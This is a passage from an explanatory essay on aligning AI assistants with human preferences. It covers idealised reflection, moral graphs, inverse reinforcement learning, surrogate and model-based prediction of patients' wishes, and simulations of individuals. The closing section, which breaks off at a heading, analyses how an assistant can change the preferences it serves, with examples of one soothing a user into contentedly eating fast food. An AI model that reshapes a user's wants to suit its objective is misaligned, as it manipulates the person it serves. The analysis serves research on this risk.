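If the option with the most first choices wins, Alice gets the strict diet. If the option with the fewest first choices drops out and the Alices vote again, the two who wanted a weekly burger switch to having no rule, which beats the strict diet by five votes to four. If the Alices instead vote on each pair of options, the weekly burger wins both its contests, by five to four and six to three. All nine Alices have finished reflecting, and each option wins under one of the rules. Trading might lead them to compromise on the weekly burger, but the outcome would depend on the rules for trading.

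### Two orders of the same arguments

Somebody has to choose such rules, and Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, explains why choosing them by reflection is harder than it looks. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value, which had been roughly his own best guess.

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote the goal of making paperclips into a particular slot in its design. We could make Clippy much cleverer and check the slot to confirm that its goal hadn't changed. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs that idealisation has to turn into definite values. On this view, a person's values are whatever idealisation produces, so we can't test it by checking whether it preserved them.

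Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, who would probably need a brain roughly the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of tiny mirrored machines that compute something he can only compare to happiness, or perhaps to abstract jazz. Carlsmith would rather create a world of puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be an enormous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have turned into an alien with a human past, and Carlsmith can't see what would settle which is true.

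A less exotic case is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now considers the book brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had shown her the truth. "Full information" presumably includes the contents of every novel, so someone has to decide whether her ideal self reads this one, and in what frame of mind.

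The order of reading may also matter. Suppose Alice starts with no view about strict diets, a score of 0, with positive scores in favour and negative scores against. An essay arguing that keeping a rule builds self-trust raises her score by 2, and one arguing that rules take the joy out of meals lowers it by 2. Once she leans one way, an essay on the other side has only half its usual effect on her. She therefore ends at 1 if she reads the essay on self-trust first, and at -1 if she reads the other one first.

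| Order | After one essay | After both essays | After rereading both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trust, then joy | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Joy, then self-trust | −2 | −1 | −2 |

The two Alices have read the same essays, but one supports strict diets and the other opposes them. Rereading the essays makes each of them more confident in her own view, whichever essay she rereads first. Both views are stable, and both Alices could truthfully say that they had considered the arguments on each side.

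It is unclear whether bias explains this result. People have to judge new arguments by the standards they already hold, and someone who has come to value self-trust may have good reason to be less impressed by an essay in praise of spontaneity. And if we corrected for bias by requiring each essay to have its full effect, both Alices would finish at 0 and the assistant would learn nothing about dinner.

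The numbers are invented, but real lives seem to be somewhat like this. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes friends with libertarians. If he had met someone else, he might have ended up with different values and been just as sure of them. Carlsmith thinks chance events like this might still shape a person's values however much that person learned.

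### Circularity and passivity

Letting the person decide how to idealise herself may not lead to one answer. If Alice trusts calm reflection more than hungry reflection, the assistant can use the calm kind, but she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about dinner. It is also unclear why her opinions about reflection should outrank her other attitudes. If reflecting by her favourite method led her to stop caring about her sister, she could sensibly conclude that something was wrong with the method.

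A person's present opinions about how to reflect could also be mistaken, so we might instead use the method she would choose after ideal reflection. This is circular, like telling people who can't agree on a voting system to choose one using the best voting system. Accepting any method that approves of itself would avoid the circularity, but that test is too easy to pass. For example, someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

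Adding checks to the reflection process doesn't remove the difficulty. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or checks on the checkers. In practice, people stop thinking when they run out of time. That reason doesn't apply to a definition of what is valuable, so any stopping point looks arbitrary.

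His remaining worry is passivity. Suppose Alice believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and she then gets full information. To decide what she should do, she now has to ask what she would do, but she would try to do what she should, which returns her to the original question. She can end the loop only by making a choice that isn't an attempt to match what another version of herself would choose, and a theory that treats every choice as such an attempt doesn't allow for that.

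Carlsmith concludes that people must partly decide who to become. A friend of his worried that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow such a self. Even if the friend would become a Voldemort under certain conditions, he still has to choose how to respond to that fact. On this view, idealised selves are advisers whom a person can trust to different degrees. Carlsmith likes to imagine a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see how his actions affect other people. He trusts it more because it is not much cleverer than he is.

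A choice may seem arbitrary if there is no standard for judging it right or wrong. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out reply to this objection, though he is moderately hopeful of finding one. A reader of the essay asked why arbitrariness should matter, since people's basic desires and instincts are arbitrary anyway and are all they have to start from.

He allows that many different procedures for reflection might lead to roughly the same place, and that even if they don't, they may agree about a lot. For example, he doubts that many of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as they can. This agreement may be enough for an assistant, since every plausible version of Alice would rather not have food poisoning.

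But the argument does count against an assistant that makes large decisions for Alice by predicting what she would choose. Suppose it correctly predicts that after ten years of thought she would give up restaurants and devote herself to farming. If Carlsmith is right, part of what would make that life hers is that she chose it, and an assistant that started arranging it now would be acting before she had made that choice. The argument is much weaker when a blood test shows that a particular meal would make her ill, because avoiding the meal doesn't involve deciding who to be.

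Some people would bet on reflection anyway. They reason that if different procedures converge, those who ignore them miss something important, and if they don't converge, no outcome is better than another, so reflecting loses nothing. A participant in the online discussion of the essay replied that this reasoning suits only people whose values are still unsettled, because someone with firm convictions could lose them to the accidental result of a process that nobody understands. Alice, for example, has little to lose by letting further reflection settle a question about diets that she has never made up her mind about, but much more to lose if the same process might change how she feels about her sister.

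### Small steps

Another reader replied that we can often trust a person to improve her own situation a little, and then trust the improved person to choose the next step. If Alice is exhausted, frightened and short of time, she can first rest and get to safety. She is then probably a better judge of whom to consult and, after consulting them, of what to study. Because each Alice approves only the next small step, nobody has to decide today whether to trust a mind the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable kind of idealisation to defer to.

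The reader conceded that the method soon becomes less useful, because once a few steps have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems, the person again faces hard questions about which kinds of idealisation are best. Even steps that look simple involve value judgements. A person is not a single coherent agent, so different procedures can balance her conflicting desires differently. In a group, the first reforms can change who holds power afterwards, and something similar may happen among Alice's desires. For example, a good night's sleep favours the desires she has when rested, which usually support the diet, even though it seems a neutral improvement.

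Small errors can also add up. If each step has a 99% chance of being one Alice would stand by, and the errors are independent, the chance that she would stand by every step is about 90% for ten steps but only about 37% for a hundred. The first Alice may also reject the final result even if every Alice along the way approved the next change. She might agree to spend five more minutes a day planning her meals, and the Alice who does so might agree to another five. After a hundred such steps, she would be planning meals for more than eight hours a day.

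A sensible safeguard is to show the original Alice from time to time where the steps have led. This would catch the meal planning, but it would also let her veto a real improvement that she doesn't yet understand, much as Yudkowsky's Last Judge could.

### Asking people which values are wiser

Experiments can partly answer how far people's views converge when they reflect. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built a method around small steps of reflection to produce a target for training AI models that represents what many people value. They rejected voting and averaging because people's values improve as they learn, and an average would discard what the wisest participants had learned.

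They define a value as a criterion a person uses to make choices and cares about for more than its usefulness. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something she cherishes. To make values specific enough to compare, they record each one as a short list of things the person pays attention to when choosing.

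A language model interviewed the participants about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. When they reflected on what they would pay attention to, they mentioned things like opportunities for her to talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. They had moved from a verdict on abortion to a way of helping the girl, which people with a different verdict might also accept.

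Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in a particular situation would become wiser. Value A counts as wiser than value B if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B, perhaps because A captures what was important about B or balances B against other things that matter. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", a network of values with arrows pointing towards the wiser ones, and used it to identify the wisest values for each situation.

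Alice's own values could form a small graph. Suppose that when choosing a meal, she sometimes asks whether it will keep her healthy and sometimes whether it will bring her closer to her friends. She might learn to ask instead whether she is looking after both herself and the people she eats with. If the new question covers everything she cared about in the old ones, an arrow runs from each old question to the new one. Each arrow compares only two values in one situation, so drawing it doesn't require a complete theory of the good life.

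*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which develops the idea further, reports that 89% of the participants, a representative sample of Americans, agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. That is impressive agreement on such divisive questions, but people can find a process fair without coming to share its conclusion, just as they can accept the result of an election without changing their minds about the candidates. Someone who judges that a change would make a person wiser is also making a prediction about reflection, and may not have gone through the change themselves.

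A moral graph may not lead to a single value, either. Its arrows could run in a circle, or lead to two values with no arrow between them. The graph would then show the disagreement without resolving it, though it would still be useful for an assistant to know where reflection divides people.

The interviewer may also influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues warn that when people express their values in long conversations with an AI, it is hard to tell what they would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. They are describing methods that record values as ordinary text. Klingefjord and colleagues use a stricter format that should filter out slogans, but a well-phrased suggestion from the interviewer could still get through.

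### Recording why someone changed

Edelman and colleagues argue that AI systems need "thick models of value", which record the structure of what people care about and the reasons behind it. A ranking of options can't show whether someone puts her career before her relationships because of ambition or social pressure. Written principles leave room for interpretation, so an AI told to be helpful still has to decide whether a student who wants the answers to a take-home exam needs the answers, an explanation or a refusal.

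With such a model, an assistant could treat some changes of mind as improvements without a fixed list of correct values. A new value might correct an error in an old one or fill a gap in it. It might also explain when each of two conflicting values should give way. For example, respect for the other person can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. If Alice says she wants to be healthy, the assistant would find out whether she cares about the longest possible life or about energy and enjoyment. If she later gave up counting calories because she realised she had wanted energy all along, the assistant could recognise this as learning.

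The approach is less helpful when each side accuses the other of leaving something out. In March, Alice may say that her January rule neglected spontaneity, while the January Alice would say that the March Alice has forgotten her health. Since each claims to be correcting the other, someone still has to judge which correction is genuine, and Carlsmith thinks Alice has to make that sort of judgement herself.

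Edelman and colleagues say thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They also say it is an open question how to tell whether an AI meant to help people think about their values is really helping them or subtly manipulating them.

### How much reflection the evidence covers

The evidence on reflection covers short periods. Savage revised his answer to the Allais problem after one redescription of the gambles, the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues lasted two weeks at most, and some people moved from slogans to more specific concerns during the moral-graph interviews. These results make it reasonable to expect that an hour's thought will sometimes improve Alice's decision about dinner, but they don't show that two copies of Alice who thought separately for ten years would agree.

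Nobody can test what a person would want with full information or after a thousand years of thought. A simulation would help only if we already knew that it reflected as the real person would, which is what we would be trying to find out. Researchers could run a smaller test by giving people the same books and discussions in different orders over a year and seeing whether their views grew closer together or further apart. The results would still be weak evidence about fifty years of reflection.

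An assistant can do a quick version of this test before relying on an estimate of what Alice would want, by working through the considerations several times, in different orders and from different starting points. If the answer keeps changing, the assistant should give Alice the main arguments and let her decide. A stable answer is some reason to trust the estimate, but every run uses the same model of Alice and may repeat the same mistake about her.

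## Whether a person's preferences can be read from behaviour

Most of the evidence an assistant has about Alice comes from her behaviour, such as what she orders, when she cooks and which suggestions she ignores. But this behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences unless the assistant also assumes something about how she makes mistakes.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function and a system learns behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wanted to model how people and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for building agents that behave successfully. A machine could instead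 copy a person's actions, but a reward function is usually a shorter description and can also apply to new situations. For example, researchers have inferred what drivers care about from the routes they drive, and used the result to guide self-driving cars in places with no recorded driving.

Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which treats the person as an expert. Most later methods assume Boltzmann rationality instead, as reward models for chatbots do: people choose better options more often, but not always. For decisions that affect what happens next, the formula is

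P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and the sum is over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in situation s and carrying on from there, and β is again her reliability.

Suppose Alice orders a burger on 90 evenings out of 100 and a salad on the other ten, and each order affects only that evening. The formula then implies that β times the difference in reward between burger and salad is about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. If β is 1, the burger is worth 2.2 points more than the salad, and if β is 2.2, it is worth one point more. Alice prefers the burger in both cases. But her orders also fit a β of −1 and a burger worth 2.2 points less than the salad, which would mean that she prefers salad and usually picks what she likes less. Researchers rule this out by assuming that β is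 positive, which they could not have learned from her orders.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even with that assumption, behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential", meaning points attached to being in a situation that cancel out over time. For example, a reward function might give Alice ten extra points for entering a restaurant and take ten away when she leaves. If every restaurant closes at eleven, the points always cancel (ignoring any discount on later rewards). Her best plan is the same with or without them, so her behaviour can't show whether they belong in the function. An assistant that included them by mistake might recommend a restaurant that never closes. Observing people in sufficiently varied surroundings can resolve the ambiguity.

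These methods also usually assume that the person's way of choosing stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and studies people who are still finding out what they like. If Alice has just moved to a new town and tries a bad noodle bar twice before she finds a good one, a method that gives all her visits equal weight will overrate the bad one.

### One record, many possible people

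A more serious problem comes from human error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function. The planner, p, is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and errors. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation, so

p(R) = π

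An observer has to infer both p and R from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the easiest case, in which the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict everything the person will do.

Suppose Alice has only one choice to make, between a burger and a salad, and always takes the burger. Rewards can range from −1 to 1. At least four explanations fit her behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for burger | Reward for salad | What she would be better off with |
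|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: takes the burger whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Greedy: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Burger |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Gives in to cravings when hungry | 0.2 | 0.8 | Salad |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the first three degenerate. The fourth is the kind of explanation a friend might give. All four predict a burger every time, so no further order could count against any of them, but they have different implications for what an assistant should do for her.

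Observing a person in different situations does not help either. If Alice eats salad at lunch and burgers at dinner, the greedy pair gives one point to salad at lunch and one to burgers at dinner. It rewards whatever she does, the anti-greedy pair penalises it, and both fit her behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward function fits every possible policy, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. They compare this to Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

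To measure how costly this ignorance could be, they use regret, the difference between the reward an assistant could have obtained for a person and the reward it actually obtains. If π is now the assistant's policy,

Reg(π, R) = (best possible reward under R) − (reward from π under R)

A theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 then gives

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · (largest regret possible for any policy and any R)

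Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. In the dinner example, the worst case is that one dish is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and the assistant orders the bad one, for a regret of 2. An assistant that always orders burgers risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected reward is 0 when 1 was available, so its regret is 1, half of the worst case. Because Alice's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, watching her does not improve this guarantee.

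The bound describes the worst case. An observer can expect to do much better if they have good reason to think the greedy explanation is far more likely than the anti-greedy one, but that reason has to come from something other than Alice's behaviour.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference tends to favour the degenerate pairs, even though these pairs look contrived.

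They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any pair that fits Alice can generate her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the shortest program for her behaviour alone. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum. The greedy pair, for example, needs only the program for her behaviour, a line that gives a point to the action that program produces, and a line that picks the action with the most points.

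A realistic pair must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A realistic account would need to include how much of each person's bid was an error and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The record of bids doesn't contain these judgements, so adding them makes the description longer.

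Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also cannot distinguish what they want from its opposite. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function produces another pair that fits the behaviour equally well and is almost as short to describe. If the realistic explanation is that Alice values her health and sometimes fails to protect it, the reversed one is that she wants to be ill and usually fails.

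All of this depends on the programming language used to measure a program's length. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the realistic pair and every other pair takes millions of characters, and the realistic pair would then be the simplest. Changing languages alters the length of any program by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations are short to write, such as reversing a sign or turning a policy into a reward function. Ordinary programming languages qualify. Choosing the invented language because it gives the right answer would mean assuming the answer that simplicity was supposed to provide.

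They prove that in reasonable languages the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. They only conjecture that realistic pairs are much more complex, because nobody has formally defined "realistic". Part of their evidence is that people have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one. The point about reversed signs does not depend on this conjecture.

Other measures of simplicity do little better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs in the table, but not mixtures of them, such as one that treats Alice as indifferent at lunch and greedy at dinner.

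### Shared assumptions about mistakes

Yet people work out what others want all the time. People who see Alice put salt in her coffee don't conclude that she likes salty coffee. Because their theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about Alice's coffee must share assumptions they did not get from watching behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a mistake and which wants are likely. They hope that building a small number of them into an AI would allow it to infer the rest from data.

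This is a good reply to general scepticism, but people agree about some mistakes much more than others. Almost everyone would say that the salt was a mistake, while many would disagree about the burger. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

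Evidence about how a person reasons might replace some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a nearly unbeatable hand who matches her opponent's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. She makes the same move in either case, although her aims are opposite. If she were a computer program, an observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner, but only if the observer knew what the parts of the program stood for. Nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

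Some researchers instead build particular biases into the planner. As Armstrong and Mindermann report, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in two papers from 2015. They inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter values a future reward at

reward / (1 + k · delay)

where k measures impatience. Suppose a burger gives Alice 6 points at dinner, a salad gives her 10 points two hours later, when she feels better for it, and k is 1 per hour. At noon, six hours before dinner, the burger is worth 6/7, or 0.86, and the salad 10/9, or 1.11, so she plans to have the salad. At dinner the burger is worth 6 and the salad only 3.3, so she has the burger. A person who discounted the future at a constant rate would never switch like this.

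An observer who treats all errors as random noise will wrongly conclude that she prefers burgers, because if she preferred salad and slipped at random on 30% of evenings, the probability of ten burgers in a row would be about six in a million. Evans and colleagues showed that this kind of repeated error leads methods based on random noise to infer the wrong preferences. A method that allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both her dinners and the plans she makes at noon, including her refusal rule. It also makes the testable prediction that she should choose more salads when she has to order hours ahead.

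But somebody still has to decide whether the discounting is a bias. One could move the same formula from the planner to the reward function and say that Alice cares more about pleasures when they are close. Then she makes no mistake at dinner, and her plan at noon counts for no more than her choice that evening. Both accounts predict the same orders. An assistant can therefore use the model to learn how Alice's choices depend on delay, but not to decide whether to follow her plan at noon or her choice at dinner.

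*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes to learn how people err instead of listing their biases in advance. The researcher collects behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and trains a system to infer the reward from the behaviour. For instance, Alice might play games with a stated goal, and the system would use her errors there to interpret her dinner orders. This avoids assuming a particular bias, which helps because earlier work found that a slightly wrong model of behaviour can produce a badly wrong reward function. But the method assumes that Alice makes the same kinds of mistake about dinner as she makes in games, and someone has to know that she was really trying to win.

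Language models might supply normative assumptions more easily, because their training text is full of people describing each other's actions as slips, temptations and regrets. A chatbot that has to explain why a woman on a diet ordered a burger will probably mention a craving, and is very unlikely to suggest that she always does the opposite of what she wants. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the text contains people's judgements about behaviour as well as the behaviour, and trusting those judgements is itself a normative assumption. The model also inherits the disagreements in its text, and will give more weight to the views of people who write a lot online.

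Later training may change these assumptions again. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) argues that alignment training moves models away from describing people as they are. Such a model could be bad at predicting what Alice will do but still identify her mistakes well, if she shares the standards it applies. So far, researchers have mainly tested how well these systems predict people, which is easier to test because the person can say whether the prediction was right.

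### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Medical researchers have studied this kind of prediction for decades. When a patient can't make a decision and has left no instructions, doctors often ask a relative or another surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Because these patients can't say whether the surrogate chose correctly, researchers test surrogates' predictions with people who can still decide. They describe hypothetical illnesses, ask each person which treatments they would want, and separately ask that person's surrogate to guess the answers.

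David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time. Those chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71% for scenarios involving dementia and similar conditions. It also lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with considerably better guesses, so the finding that discussion does not help may not hold everywhere.

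A follow-up suggests that much of the surrogates' success came from knowing what most people want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are higher than 68% probably because these scenarios were easier.)

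High accuracy can even hide a complete lack of insight into the individual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 surrogates guessed whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so saying yes for everyone would have worked better. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce given how often each group says yes:

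kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When asked whether the patient would join an "adaptive" clinical trial, surrogates said yes for half the patients and no for the rest, and kappa was −0.02.

### Algorithms that predict for patients

If a one-line rule predicts a patient's wishes as well as a spouse does, a better statistical model might predict them more accurately. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used information typical of medical records, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners.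 The best was right 70.6% of the time, so it was still wrong about more than a quarter of people on a question of life and death.

Some critics reject prediction from group statistics, even if it is accurate, because it ignores the patient's own reasons. To meet this objection, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed fine-tuning a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, whose husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. Her own writing might show that she would accept tube feeding, even if statistics suggest that most women of her age and background would refuse it.

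In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that a model trained on a patient's writing learns to write like her, which is a different task from choosing as she would. If she wrote in her emails what she wanted, her family can read them and also see when she wrote them, to whom, and whether she was joking. If she didn't, the model will rely on patterns in the general population while still sounding like her. Marchegiani recommends a search tool that finds her relevant statements and shows them word for word.

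The warning about misleading fluency is convincing, and a search tool would be safer for a grieving family. But the dilemma leaves out an intermediate case. A hundred remarks about hospitals, independence and an uncle's last months might reveal a good deal about a person, even if none mentions tube feeding. Close friends seem to rely on such evidence, although the record of human surrogates is a reason not to expect too much from it.

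As of April 2026, the personalised predictor had not yet undergone formal testing. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, and accept that nobody can fully validate such a tool. The patient may have left no record of her preferences, and she can't answer while she is incapacitated. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. They conclude that researchers should compare every method on the same hypothetical scenarios, so that they can at least identify the least bad one.

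### Simulations of individuals

The largest tests of personalised simulation come from survey research. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys, personality tests and economic games with real money. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) was then given information about one person at a time, excluding the answers it had to predict, and was asked to answer as that person would. These are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

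| Method of prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic data | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

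Detailed information about a person clearly helps to predict their answers. Predictions based only on age, sex, politics and similar facts were hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. Using interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and the person's own consistency.

Reports of this research often quote a figure of about 85%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that this is a "normalised" accuracy, meaning the simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Earp and colleagues (2026) cite it as if it were plain accuracy. Dividing in this way raises every method's score. On the figures in the table, predicting the most common answer for everyone would have a normalised accuracy of 75%.

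A system can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose Alice answers yes to a question 80% of the time, at random. Two of her answers will agree only 68% of the time, but a system that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. So a simulation that predicts people's answers only as accurately as they repeat them may still miss some of what is stable about them.

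The simulations did worse on behaviour than on opinions. In the economic games, simulations using interview and survey data did no better than those using demographic data. The simulated people also came closer than the real ones to the choices that would earn them the most money, and neither better information nor further training reduced this distortion.

Other studies find that models capture less about individuals. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies using simulations built from more than 500 answers per person. The simulations' original developers had reported an accuracy of 71.7%. Wang and colleagues found that the simulations could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differed from the average. They point out that randomly reassigning the simulated answers among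 the real people would leave the averages unchanged. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that when models predicted personality scores from a person's writing, many stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits.

These results are consistent if simulations mostly capture what people have in common, and a long interview adds a moderate amount of information about the individual. That is useful to an assistant choosing a film for Alice. But a system that leans towards the average will be wrong when her wishes are unusual, which is when she most needs it to reflect her own preferences.

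### Predicted answers and reflective ones

A perfect predictor of a person's answers would also predict their mistakes. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article on making medical decisions for children, separates substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on that decision. Accuracy tests address only the factual question, and the patient's decision may rest on a false belief. Suppose a man says he would want resuscitation because it nearly always works on television. A prediction that he would want it counts as correct. He might have refused if he had known the real odds for someone in his condition, but the tests don't measure what he would have said with that knowledge.

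Success on ordinary survey questions is also weak evidence that a simulated Alice would reflect as the real one would. A system can predict Alice's current opinions from her religion, job and politics without being able to predict which arguments would change her mind.

The simulations' tendency to choose too rationally doesn't show what a person would want on reflection. An idealised person is supposed to make fewer errors, but the games measure rationality by money earned. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum with another, who has no say, and the first player earns most by keeping everything. Someone who gives half away hasn't made a mistake that reflection would correct. A simulation that keeps more than she would is wrong about her, and treating it as her wiser self would leave out a value she may hold very firmly.

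Researchers could test how well the simulations predict the results of short periods of reflection. They could record people's answers, give half the people relevant facts and a few days to think, and then ask everyone again. The other half would show how many answers change without new information. The simulations would have to predict which people in the first group changed their minds, and in which direction. A good result would be some evidence that an assistant can estimate what Alice would want after a few days' thought.

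## What happens when the AI changes the preferences it serves

A system that can predict which arguments would change Alice's mind can also use those arguments on her. If its success depends on her preferences, it can succeed by satisfying the ones she has or by changing them to match what it provides. The assistant that soothed Alice into eating fast food contentedly changed her preferences.

### A model in which wants can change

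Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem with a model they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, standard in reinforcement learning, has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

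The same event can therefore have several scores. The January Alice has an opinion about a burger eaten in March, and the March Alice may score the same burger differently. From the standpoint of θ, the expected total of the AI's policy π over H steps is

EU_θ(π) = E[R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(step H)]

H is the AI's horizon, or how many steps ahead it plans.

Existing methods of learning reward functions can't reliably separate what a person cares about from what she believes or how hungry she is, so a change in θ may not mean her values have changed.

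A case is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best from every standpoint the person could come to have:

no π maximises EU_θ(π) for every reachable θ

Whether to poison Alice's dinner is not ambiguous in this sense, but whether to encourage her diet probably is.

People also change without any help from AI. The natural reward evolution is the way a person's evaluations would develop if the AI always did nothing, a policy written π_noop. Because chance plays a part, it is a probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states:

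P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

An AI influences the person if its policy produces a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy π* that is optimal under that objective does so:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

This definition includes side effects. Suppose an assistant is rewarded only for fast delivery, so it always orders from the burger bar next door, and Alice gradually comes to love burgers. Her new taste doesn't increase the assistant's reward, but the objective still creates an influence incentive because every optimal policy changes what she wants.

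### When influencing Bob pays off

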